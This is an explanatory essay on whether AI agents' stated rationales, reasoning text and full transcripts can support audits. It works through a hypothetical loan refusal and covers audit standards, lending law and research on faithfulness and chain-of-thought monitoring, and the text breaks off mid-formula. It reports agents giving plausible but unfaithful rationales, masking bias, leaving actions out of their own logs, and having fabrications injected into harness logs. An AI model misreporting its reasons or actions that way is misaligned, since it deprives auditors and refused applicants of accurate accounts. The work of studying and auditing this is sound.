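# Can an AI agent's stated reasoning support an audit? Rationales compared with full transcript replay

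## What an AI agent leaves behind for an auditor

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. Agents edit codebases, handle customer requests and process applications. When an agent refuses a loan or rewrites part of a program, it usually leaves an account of why. An internal auditor or regulator who later has to check that decision can read this account. They may also be able to get the record of the whole run, and sometimes they can run the agent again.

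The agent's account is unusual evidence because the system under examination wrote it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) observe in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that research on trust in automation had assumed that a designer decides what a display shows and what a log records. With an agent, the same model generates the plan, the commentary and the closing summary. Its account can misdescribe what caused a decision, which is a failure of faithfulness, and it can separately misdescribe what the agent did, which is a failure of report accuracy. (Some papers use "faithfulness" for both.) An account can fail on both counts and still be plausible, meaning convincing to a reader.

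### The agent loop, and a refused loan

*How the agent loop works*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the cycle. The model receives the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. It then produces text, a request to call one or more tools, or both. The surrounding software, usually called the scaffold or harness, runs the tools and returns the results to the model, which produces its next output. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

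A turn is one model output, including any tool call it makes, plus the result of that call. Usage varies, and elsewhere in its documentation Anthropic counts everything up to the final answer as a single turn, so an auditor comparing turn counts should check which definition applies.

A hypothetical lender uses an agent to process loan applications. The lender's rule is that an applicant's monthly debt repayments may not exceed 43% of monthly income.

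1. The agent opens the applicant's file. Income is 5,000 a month and debt repayments are 1,400. The file also contains an address with a postcode.
2. The agent requests a credit report. The tool returns reports on two people of the same name.
3. In the text it writes before acting, the agent notes the ambiguity and picks the first report. It adds that person's repayment of 900 to the 1,400, which makes 2,300, or 46% of income, and it enters a refusal.
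4. The agent writes its rationale, which says only that the debt-to-income ratio exceeds the limit, and stops.

The first report belonged to somebody else. With the right report, the repayments stay at 1,400 and the ratio is 28%, well within the limit. The rationale still accurately describes what the agent calculated.

How much of this survives depends on what the developer saved. The scaffold can keep an execution log, a record of tool calls and their results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent does not write this log, so it can be used to check the agent's own text. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), lists seven things worth recording: the goal, the agent's beliefs about the world, its plans (including rejected alternatives), its memory, tool inputs and outputs, the policies in force, and outcomes. In the loan case, the most important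 of these is the rejected alternative, the second credit report. A developer can also save very little. Anthropic's toolkit emits a separate message for each stage of the loop, and a program that handles only the last message keeps just the closing text, the cost and whether the run succeeded.

### Five kinds of stated reasoning

Stated reasoning is any account an agent gives of why it acted. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for self-explaining systems, sorts explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event they explain. For agents, it also matters who the text was written for and whether another model rewrote it before the reader saw it.

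Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what the model writes before its answer or action. In the loan case, the agent mentions the ambiguity only there. Most outside auditors will never see this text for the leading commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and OpenAI does not expose it either. Both companies can return an encrypted copy. A developer cannot read it but can send it back so that the model continues from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a separate channel for the raw reasoning, so whoever runs the model can store it.

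Providers offer a reasoning summary instead. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and current Claude models return an empty field by default. Missing reasoning in a stored run may therefore reflect this default and doesn't show that the model did none. OpenAI includes a summary only when the developer asks for one. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't check this without the original reasoning. In the loan case, the summary would help an auditor only if it kept one remark about two people with the same name. Asking the agent to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable alternative, because several current Claude models may refuse.

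Agents also write plans at the outset and short notes between tool calls. Anthropic calls its version a progress update and describes it as a note, written for the person watching, on what the model has just found and what it will do next. That makes it a different kind of evidence from reasoning text, but the two are easy to confuse in storage because, when a developer turns summaries on, Anthropic returns both in the same format with nothing to tell them apart. OpenAI provides a label, "commentary", to separate such notes from the final answer, and warns that without it some workflows treat an opening note as the final answer. A plan records only what the agent intended at one moment, and the agent may do something else.

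The work report is the agent's closing message to the user about what it did and what resulted. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an agent runs tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and closes with a single sentence saying that it fixed the bug and the tests pass. An auditor can check that sentence against the execution log. The loan rationale is harder to classify because it both reports that the ratio came out above the limit and offers that result as the reason for refusing. Confirming the ratio in the log doesn't establish that the agent refused because of it.

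Finally, an auditor can ask the agent to explain itself. This takes only one question, but the answer is new text written after the event. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers had six frontier models judge which answer a teenager had written, told them which one it was, and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and its judgments were also the most governed by stereotypes. The study concludes that explanations of this kind are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the judgment.

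A model will also defend a decision it never made. The experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) fixed in advance the answer the model had to explain, so whenever the model had chosen differently, it justified an answer that was not its own. The paper separates these forced justifications from reports on a real decision. An auditor who pastes the refusal into a fresh session and asks for the reasons risks getting a forced justification. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens models' after-the-fact explanations to confabulation in people, citing a 1977 study in which Nisbett and Wilson found that healthy adults gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not reflect how they had chosen. The similarity is only structural and does not show that the two have the same cause.

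### The full transcript and three meanings of replay

The full transcript is everything the model received and produced, in order: instructions, reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and messages. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript similarly and also calls it a "trace" or "trajectory". Because providers withhold some of this material, an outside auditor will seldom have a complete transcript. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, and only 670 contained any reasoning entries. The reasoning in those sessions had a median length of 40 characters, which the researchers take as a sign that it was summarized.

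Even a complete transcript covers only the agent's own software, not the outside systems it acts on. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling the user it has booked a flight, but the booking succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, considers an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may contain two messages and two responses without showing whether the payment service acted once or twice. Jarmak proposes a log with separate entries for sending the call, for its outside effect, and for saving the result. Jarmak presents this as a sound design but notes that no controlled study has compared it with plain transcripts. In the loan case, an auditor who wants to know whether the applicant received a refusal letter has to check the system that sends letters.

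"Replay" has three meanings, and auditors who use the word in a report should say which one they mean. Re-reading means going through a stored transcript without running anything. Re-execution means running the agent again on its recorded inputs to see whether it acts the same way. Counterfactual replay means running the agent many times from a chosen turn with one thing changed, to measure the effect of that change.

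An auditor who re-executes a run must choose which parts to run again. A credit bureau may return different data today, so the auditor will usually want to supply the recorded tool results. Jarmak describes systems that also feed back the recorded model outputs to reproduce the old behaviour exactly. This tests the surrounding software well but doesn't test the model, which makes no new decisions. To test the model, the auditor has to keep the tool results fixed and let the model generate again. Its output then varies from run to run, so a few matching runs are weak evidence of consistency. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row about 42% of the time. Similarly, an agent that refuses a given applicant 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of refusing them in three runs out of three.

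For counterfactual replay, Jarmak starts from the state saved just before the step of interest, replaces the decision or input at that step, and runs the rest as a new branch. The original branch stays unchanged in the record. If events aren't labeled by branch, a log can look consistent while mixing events from two incompatible runs.

### Four audit questions

Raza and colleagues say auditors need reproducible traces and evidence linking outcomes to decisions. In practice, auditing an agent's decision means answering four questions: what happened, whether it broke a rule, what caused it, and whether it would happen again. The table applies these questions to the refused loan.

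| Record | What happened? | Did it break a rule? | What caused it? | Would it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The refusal and one stated ground | Refusal looks correct | A claim to test | No evidence |
| Execution log | Both credit reports came back; the agent refused | Exposes the wrong report, once someone checks identities | Points to the wrong report | No evidence |
| Full transcript | Also that the agent noticed the ambiguity | Also holds the instructions the agent was under | Points to the wrong report; nothing on the postcode | No evidence |
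| Re-execution | Nothing new | Nothing new | Little | How often, for this file |
| Counterfactual replay | Nothing new | Nothing new | The effect of whatever the auditor changes | How often, under each change |

On the second question, the rationale is misleading. It cites the correct rule, and an auditor who had nothing else would probably pass the file. The log is enough to find the error, since anyone who compares the two reports with the applicant's details can redo the sum and get 28%. Whether the agent also broke a rule by guessing depends on what its instructions said about uncertain identity. The full transcript contains those instructions and the agent's remark about the ambiguity. An auditor may reasonably consider it a more serious control failure if the agent wrote down a doubt and then ignored it than if it never noticed the duplicate.

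The cause is harder to establish. From the transcript, the wrong report appears to be the obvious cause, because the 900 accounts for the whole difference between 28% and 46%. But this is an inference from the transcript's figures, and testing it requires a run with the correct report.

The agent had the postcode from the first turn, but neither the rationale nor any other part of the transcript mentions it again. An auditor therefore has no lead to follow up, and can't tell from the transcript whether the postcode made no difference or decided the choice between the two reports.

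The second possibility is plausible. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, presented 8,373 real mortgage applications to four language models twice, with identical finances but different neighbourhood data. One version described a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one model refused 54.7% of the first version and 34.0% of the second. The models had to pick their reasons for refusal from a standard list of nine, of which only "other" could cover the neighbourhood. These were small open models that received the minority share as a number in the prompt, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about any lender's actual system, but the method of detection applies to such systems too. No single refusal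 in the study would have looked wrong, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers ran each application in both versions.

Those models gave only a decision and a list of codes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and changing a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the change reversed the decision, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, each explanation would have looked like an ordinary underwriting judgment on its own, but the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the application it rejected and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the one it approved.

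## What audit standards and laws accept as evidence

Financial auditors have long worked with explanations written by the party they are auditing. When a finance director gives a reason for a late payment, for example, the auditor has to decide how much that reason proves. Auditing standards guide this decision by ranking evidence according to who produced it and how the auditor obtained it. The standards were written with companies and their staff in mind, so using the ranking for an AI agent is an analogy, but much of it still applies.

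### Asking, inspecting and reperforming

Many countries base their audit rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the UK versions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets separate rules for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020) both distinguish inquiry (asking people questions) from inspection (examining records), recalculation (checking arithmetic) and reperformance (independently repeating a procedure the company performed).

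Inquiry is the weakest of these on its own. Under the PCAOB standard, answers from company personnel can't by themselves support a conclusion that a control works. Under the FRC's text, inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement, but alone it ordinarily can't show that there is none. By the same reasoning, the agent's remark in the loan case about two people with the same name is useful evidence of a problem, but its rationale, which mentions no problem, is poor evidence that none existed.

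Recalculation would not have caught the error either, because an auditor who divides 2,300 by 5,000 gets 46%, as the agent did. Reperformance would have caught it, because the auditor would have independently matched the applicant's identity to a credit report and arrived at 28%. Rerunning the agent is a different procedure. If the same model picks the first report again, the matching result shows only that the mistake is repeatable, but the auditor may wrongly take it as confirmation.

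Both standards also rank evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable party outside the company is generally more reliable than internal evidence, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. Originals are more reliable than converted versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. The FRC's text also ranks documents above oral evidence, for example a record written at the time of a meeting above a later oral account.

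By these tests, the strongest evidence in the loan case is the credit bureau's own record of whom a report describes. The execution log comes next, provided the lender controls who can alter it. A reasoning summary is converted from the original reasoning, and outsiders can't inspect the conversion. An explanation requested months later resembles a later oral account, except that it is in writing. Reasoning text at least dates from the time of the decision, but this helps less than it would for a person's notes. Early notes are valuable mainly because people later forget or revise their stories, whereas a model can misdescribe the cause of a decision while making it. Asking the agent several more times would add little, because the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

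Auditors sometimes have to rely on stated reasons. They may find little evidence to corroborate what management says it intends to do, according to the FRC's text. The FRC suggests looking at management's stated reasons for its choice, its ability to carry out the plan, and its history of doing what it said it would. An agent's history could serve a similar purpose if someone had measured how often its stated reasons matched the causes of its decisions.

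### Occurrence and completeness

An auditor can check whether the events in a record happened and whether the record includes every event it should. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020) calls these occurrence and completeness, and they need tests that run in opposite directions. To test whether recorded debts to suppliers are real, an auditor can start from the ledger and look for supporting documents. To find debts missing from the ledger, the auditor has to start from other sources, such as unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements.

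The same applies to an agent. An auditor can test occurrence by tracing each logged refusal letter to the system that sends letters. To find unlogged letters, the auditor has to start from that system and look for a matching log entry for each letter, because reading a transcript can't by itself reveal a letter that was never recorded in it.

Agents make completeness harder to test because many of their actions leave only electronic traces. The FRC's text gives the example of a telephone company, whose auditors can't observe past calls and so rely mostly on testing the controls that capture call data and pass it to the billing system. An auditor of an agent may similarly have to test the logging software before relying on the log.

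The IAASB is revising these standards. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard setter, the new ISA 500 would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not just consider it as they must now. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the attributes of reliability. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, and invites comments until December 15, 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the fourth quarter of 2027. With the proposed lead time of about 18 months, auditors would first apply it to financial periods beginning around mid-2029.

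### What makes a claim about an agent checkable

An audit of an agent's decisions would usually fall outside financial auditing. The international standard for other kinds of assurance work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, sets conditions that a practitioner must check before accepting the job. The criteria must be suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral, and the practitioner must expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If the client can't correct an unmet condition, the practitioner must decline unless the law requires the work. If a lender wanted assurance about what its agent's reasoning text contains, the practitioner might have to decline because the model's provider withholds that text.

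Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts these conditions to the statements that companies make about their agents, such as "every action is logged". A claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy the agent is supposed to follow, including its version;
2. the actions and the period covered;
3. the records required, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
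4. the rule for turning those records into a verdict.

An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" because it specifies neither a policy nor which actions it covers. If the claim is instead that every action in scope met a policy, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one authenticated action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. When the alleged violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the auditor can call the claim contradicted only if the record that should hold the approval is complete for the period.

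The lender could claim that every applicant refused in March had a debt-to-income ratio above 43%, calculated from the applicant's credit report. A single file from the credit bureau would then contradict the claim. The required records wouldn't include the rationale.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao's example uses invented records and no actual agent. In it, a firm's document agent can read one folder, summarize it and email documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Its policy, P-7, requires a grant to cover every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. It must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant can cover a batch of documents for one recipient.

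The auditable version of the claim covers only March 2026 and only the agent's external emails with attachments, and it states that each of them met version 3 of P-7. This is narrower than the firm's statement, since it leaves out emails without attachments and accepts batch approval. Three parties write the records: the agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries. The claim then meets five states of evidence:

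- State A: the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address. It contains no record of what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.
- State B: for one email, all three logs agree. The server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and at 10:02:15 the gateway delivered a file with the same hash to the same recipient. This email complied, but support for the March claim requires a match for every other delivery too.
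- State C: for another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log shows that the user confirmed it in the chat interface. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant. The March claim is contradicted.
- State D: the agent's entry for a third email names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.
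- State E: the agent's log carries valid signatures and lists three emails with attachments. The gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. This email is also undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

State C shows most clearly how weak an agent's own record of approval can be. The confirmation probably reflects something the user did, but it establishes only that the interface recorded a confirmation under the user's account, which is not what P-7 called for. It also doesn't show what the user understood or intended, and according to Zhao, none of the three records can.

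### Why a signed log can be incomplete

A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries in a log. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, reveals later changes to the entries if an outside party has kept a copy of an earlier hash for comparison. Neither method can detect that an event was never logged.

Zhao gives a short proof of this. Suppose an agent sends two emails, a and b, with valid grants, and its log lists both. In a second possible history, it also sends a third email, c, without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Signatures don't help, because they are valid in both histories. A gateway record of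 c distinguishes the two histories, and a complete grant log with no grant for c then contradicts the claim.

This argument implies that auditing agents requires three conditions beyond ordinary audit practice. The first, coverage, requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a record of every action kept by a party other than the agent and its operator. The second, authorization, requires independent records showing that a person approved the specific details the policy names, such as the recipient and the file. The third requires auditors to test completeness separately from integrity, the property that signatures and hash chains protect. No sound rule can return "supported" unless all three conditions are met, and meeting them may not be enough.

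The proof assumes that independent writers record accurately and that the audited party omits actions but does not invent them. Real logs may not meet these assumptions. Zhao cites *Hearsay* (2026), in which Dai, Yang and colleagues injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

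The operator's software writes the execution log, so the log is internal evidence in an audit of the operator, even though the model doesn't write it. For many purposes, an auditor can test a work report using the log alone, but checking whether the operator's records leave anything out requires a record from a second writer. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and limiting that writer's record to the fields the decision rule needs, partly for privacy.

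The method is untested, as Zhao has proposed but not run an experiment that would plant known violations, delete or trim records, and count the wrong verdicts. The method also covers only the first two audit questions, what happened and whether it broke a rule. A claim that postcodes played no part in the lender's refusals could name a policy, a scope and a decision rule, but the usual logs would not show whether it is true. The necessary record would come from rerunning applications with different postcodes.

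Draft technical standards leave many of these choices open. Zhao reviewed the versions current in September 2026:

| Draft or guidance | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI 300-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Documentation of datasets and models | Whole systems, including approval steps |
| NIST's AI 200-2 | Evaluation; warns that benchmarks often measure proxies | Whether results transfer to a new deployment |
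| AIMS, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet protocols | Tamper-evident audit records; a confirmation in an interface is not in itself an authorization | The policy itself; details such as an email's recipient are not among its minimum audit fields |
| *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from the security group OWASP | Security risks; asks operators to log the details that AIMS omits | Which records would settle a particular claim |

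None of these creates a legal duty.

### Laws that require records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it doesn't require them to give reasons. The recorded events must include those that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A log could therefore comply with Article 12 and still leave an auditor in State E.

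The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to Zhao, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so the earlier date would generally apply to a lender's agent. A coding agent would usually not be high-risk.

Canada's Guideline E-23 is also mainly about records, but of models rather than individual decisions. It comes from the federal regulator of banks and insurers, covers AI models, and takes effect on May 1, 2027. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and document, review and monitor them throughout their use. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) described the guideline as a deadline for proving how AI makes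 decisions. That proof is for the regulator, and the guideline gives a refused applicant no right to reasons.

### Laws that require reasons

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as a lender, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 requires only this explanation. It excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

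EU data protection law often requires an explanation of an automated decision. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as insufficient. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

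Under this ruling, an agent's full transcript is not a sufficient explanation, even if it is useful to an auditor. A plausible rationale is also insufficient unless it describes what the system actually did with the data. The court suggests a counterfactual statement as an alternative, but a lender can't responsibly make one about an agent without testing it. The company must provide the reasons. If it claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

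### US credit law and late reasons

When a US lender refuses credit, the law requires it to give reasons and keep records. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Citing only the lender's internal standards or a failing credit score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a convincing reason that played no part in the decision would not comply. For consumer credit, the lender must generally keep the application, the information it used and the statement of reasons for 25 months.

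The hypothetical agent's rationale would look acceptable under Regulation B, since the agent did consider the debt-to-income ratio. The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant a better chance of finding the mistake, because it requires the lender to name the credit bureau whose report it used in refusing credit and to tell the applicant about the right to a free copy. That report would show no repayment of 900.

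None of these laws on private decisions expressly bars a company from writing its explanation after the decision. US administrative law is stricter with federal agencies. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons in a memo written nine months after the decision. The agency could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but it couldn't defend the old decision on new grounds. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) are more willing to use late reasons from AI systems. In *Follow the Norm*, they argue that accountability means judging the explanation offered, even if the system produced it afterwards.

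A reason given on time can still be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. Internal records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question long before anyone raised that purpose, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason appeared contrived and sent the decision back.

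## What a stated reason could prove in principle

The Supreme Court could call the census rationale contrived because internal records showed how the decision was made. To judge an agent's rationale in the same way, an auditor first needs a definition of when a stated reason matches the cause of a decision. Researchers have proposed one that is hard to meet. Others argue that rationales are worth auditing even when they don't meet it.

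### Four criteria for a faithful explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the model's output. A faithful explanation can leave out most of the internal computation, as long as it gets the causes right. The four parts of the definition are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

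These criteria were designed for reasoning text, which comes before the answer and can influence it. The loan agent wrote its rationale after entering the refusal, so changing the rationale's wording could not have changed the decision. When a rationale is written after the decision, an auditor has to test the stated factor instead, in this case the debt-to-income ratio.

Causal relevance applies to each step of the reasoning. A statement is irrelevant if the model still reaches the same answer when the statement is replaced with its opposite. An auditor could edit the loan agent's reasoning text so that the ratio comes out below 43%, then let the agent continue. A second refusal would suggest that the ratio didn't matter. But this test can miss a real cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. If the applicant had also missed several payments, and either problem was enough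 for a refusal, removing one wouldn't change the decision. Barez and colleagues describe a similar redundancy inside models. A model working out the square root of 144 may recall the answer and calculate it at the same time, so deleting the written step leaves the answer unchanged.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that adds the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, to get 30. If the prompt also contains a line giving the total as 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without saying where it came from. In the loan case, the file might contain a colleague's note reading "probably decline". The agent could refuse the loan because of the note and then write out a correct ratio calculation. Every line of its stated reasoning would be true, and the refusal would follow from the lender's rule, but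 the agent would have refused even without the calculation.

An explanation is complete only if it includes every factor that was critical to the outcome. The loan rationale is incomplete because it omits the choice between the two credit reports. The reasoning text includes that choice but gives no reason for picking the first report. If the postcode determined the choice, the reasoning text is also incomplete, and nothing in it would show the omission. An auditor can't confirm completeness by reading an explanation, because they would also have to rule out influences that nobody wrote down.

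Soundness means that the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic or legal constraints. The loan agent's arithmetic is sound, but its handling of the duplicate is not, because it guessed at an identity it could have checked. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent about whether faithfulness requires soundness. They say that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. For an audit, it makes more sense to treat soundness as a separate question. An accurate record of a careless guess is valuable evidence, and a definition of faithfulness that required soundness would class that record as unfaithful.

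An account that fails one of these tests may still be useful, depending on how it fails. Barez and colleagues describe three patterns, which the table applies to the loan case.

| Failure | How it could look in the loan case | How to detect it | What the text is still worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalization | The agent refuses because of a note in the file and cites the ratio | Rerun the case without the note | Misleading, since it describes a process that did not decide the case |
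| Silent error correction | The agent writes that the ratio is 56%, then uses 46% without comment | Read the text closely | Partly useful: the result is right, but the written route to it is not |
| Latent shortcut | The agent partly recognizes the answer from similar cases, as well as doing the division it writes out | Examine the model's internals | Useful once checked: it omits something but is not false |

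The first pattern is the most serious for an auditor, and careful reading won't expose it if the text is coherent.

### Convincing text and faithful text

None of the four criteria depends on how an explanation strikes a reader. An explanation can be consistent and still support a wrong answer, as an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned three open models with 9 to 12 billion parameters on inverted social norms, such as rules of thumb that favour cheating. The fine-tuned LLaMA gave answers that were wrong by the reference norm but internally consistent in 63.4% of 1,819 test cases, compared with 8.3% for the original. The exact share is uncertain, because the two AI judges that graded the answers agreed only weakly on whether a stated rule fitted the action. Still, an auditor who tested rationales only for coherence would pass many of these answers. Nguyen and colleagues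 warn that a clear, consistent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a vague one.

AI researchers also rely on the text more than the evidence allows, according to Barez and colleagues. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort each paper, based on excerpts, into one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on the reasoning for safety. In 21.7% of papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. This was true of 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics, and 3 of 13 in law and finance, where the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

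The overall figure may be too high. A human classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two labels were within one level of each other for 80% of them. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the human did not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, in line with its rate for the full set, the human disagreed with nearly half of those placements. Most of the disputed papers used reasoning text somewhere in their method but didn't claim that it explained the model.

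Barez and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. They want anyone who offers reasoning text as an explanation to test its faithfulness and report the result. They also recommend continuing to use reasoning text for communication and monitoring.

### Enough information to detect misconduct

A stated reason doesn't have to explain a decision to be useful for monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether someone can use the reasoning text to detect misbehaviour. It treats faithfulness as impossible to measure directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. The loan agent's remark about the duplicate name meets the standard for monitorability, even though it doesn't explain why the agent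 picked the first report.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They had an AI grader score five reasoning models on difficult questions the models had answered correctly. Average legibility was between 97% and 99.9%, and average coverage was between 95% and 99.4%.

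A text can have high coverage and still omit something that influenced the model. The loan agent could get full coverage by writing out its sum and the 43% rule, because a reader could derive the refusal from them, even if the postcode had affected the choice of report.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions. They argue that on a sufficiently hard task, a model has to work through intermediate steps in writing, so the text is part of the computation. On an easy task, the model may not need the text, which could then be a rationalization. This argument offers some assurance against misconduct that takes elaborate planning, such as disguising a series of payments, but little against bias in lending, because favouring one credit report over another takes no planning.

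### What the full transcript adds

Information theory can make the comparison between a rationale and a full transcript precise. Let R be the rationale, T the full transcript, and Y any fact the auditor wants to know, such as whether the agent used the wrong person's credit report. The mutual information I(Y;R) is the average amount by which reading R reduces uncertainty about Y. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. I(Y;T|R) is the further reduction that T provides to someone who has already read R. Because T contains R, reading the transcript amounts to reading the rationale and then everything else, so the two quantities add up:

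I(Y;T) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;T|R)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the transcript is at least as informative as the rationale about any Y. An ideal reader, who knows exactly how transcripts relate to the facts and draws the best possible conclusion, therefore never does worse with T than with R alone. Such a reader can always ignore everything in T except R.

Suppose the lender's agent refused 1,000 applicants with the same one-line rationale, but used the wrong credit report for 100 of them. Before the auditor reads anything, their uncertainty about whether a given file has this error is about 0.47 bits. Reading the rationale doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because it is identical in every file, so I(Y;R) is zero. If the transcripts contain enough personal details to match each report to its applicant, reading them removes all 0.47 bits.

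The result is less encouraging if Y is whether the postcode affected the decision. An ideal reader could infer something about Y from the postcode in the file, because they would already know how the agent treats each postcode. A real auditor would have to run experiments to find that out.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply the same mathematics to monitors. In their notation, X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning text, O is the output, and Y is an attribute of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats its tests. They compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The difference in accuracy, which they call the uplift δ, has a ceiling:

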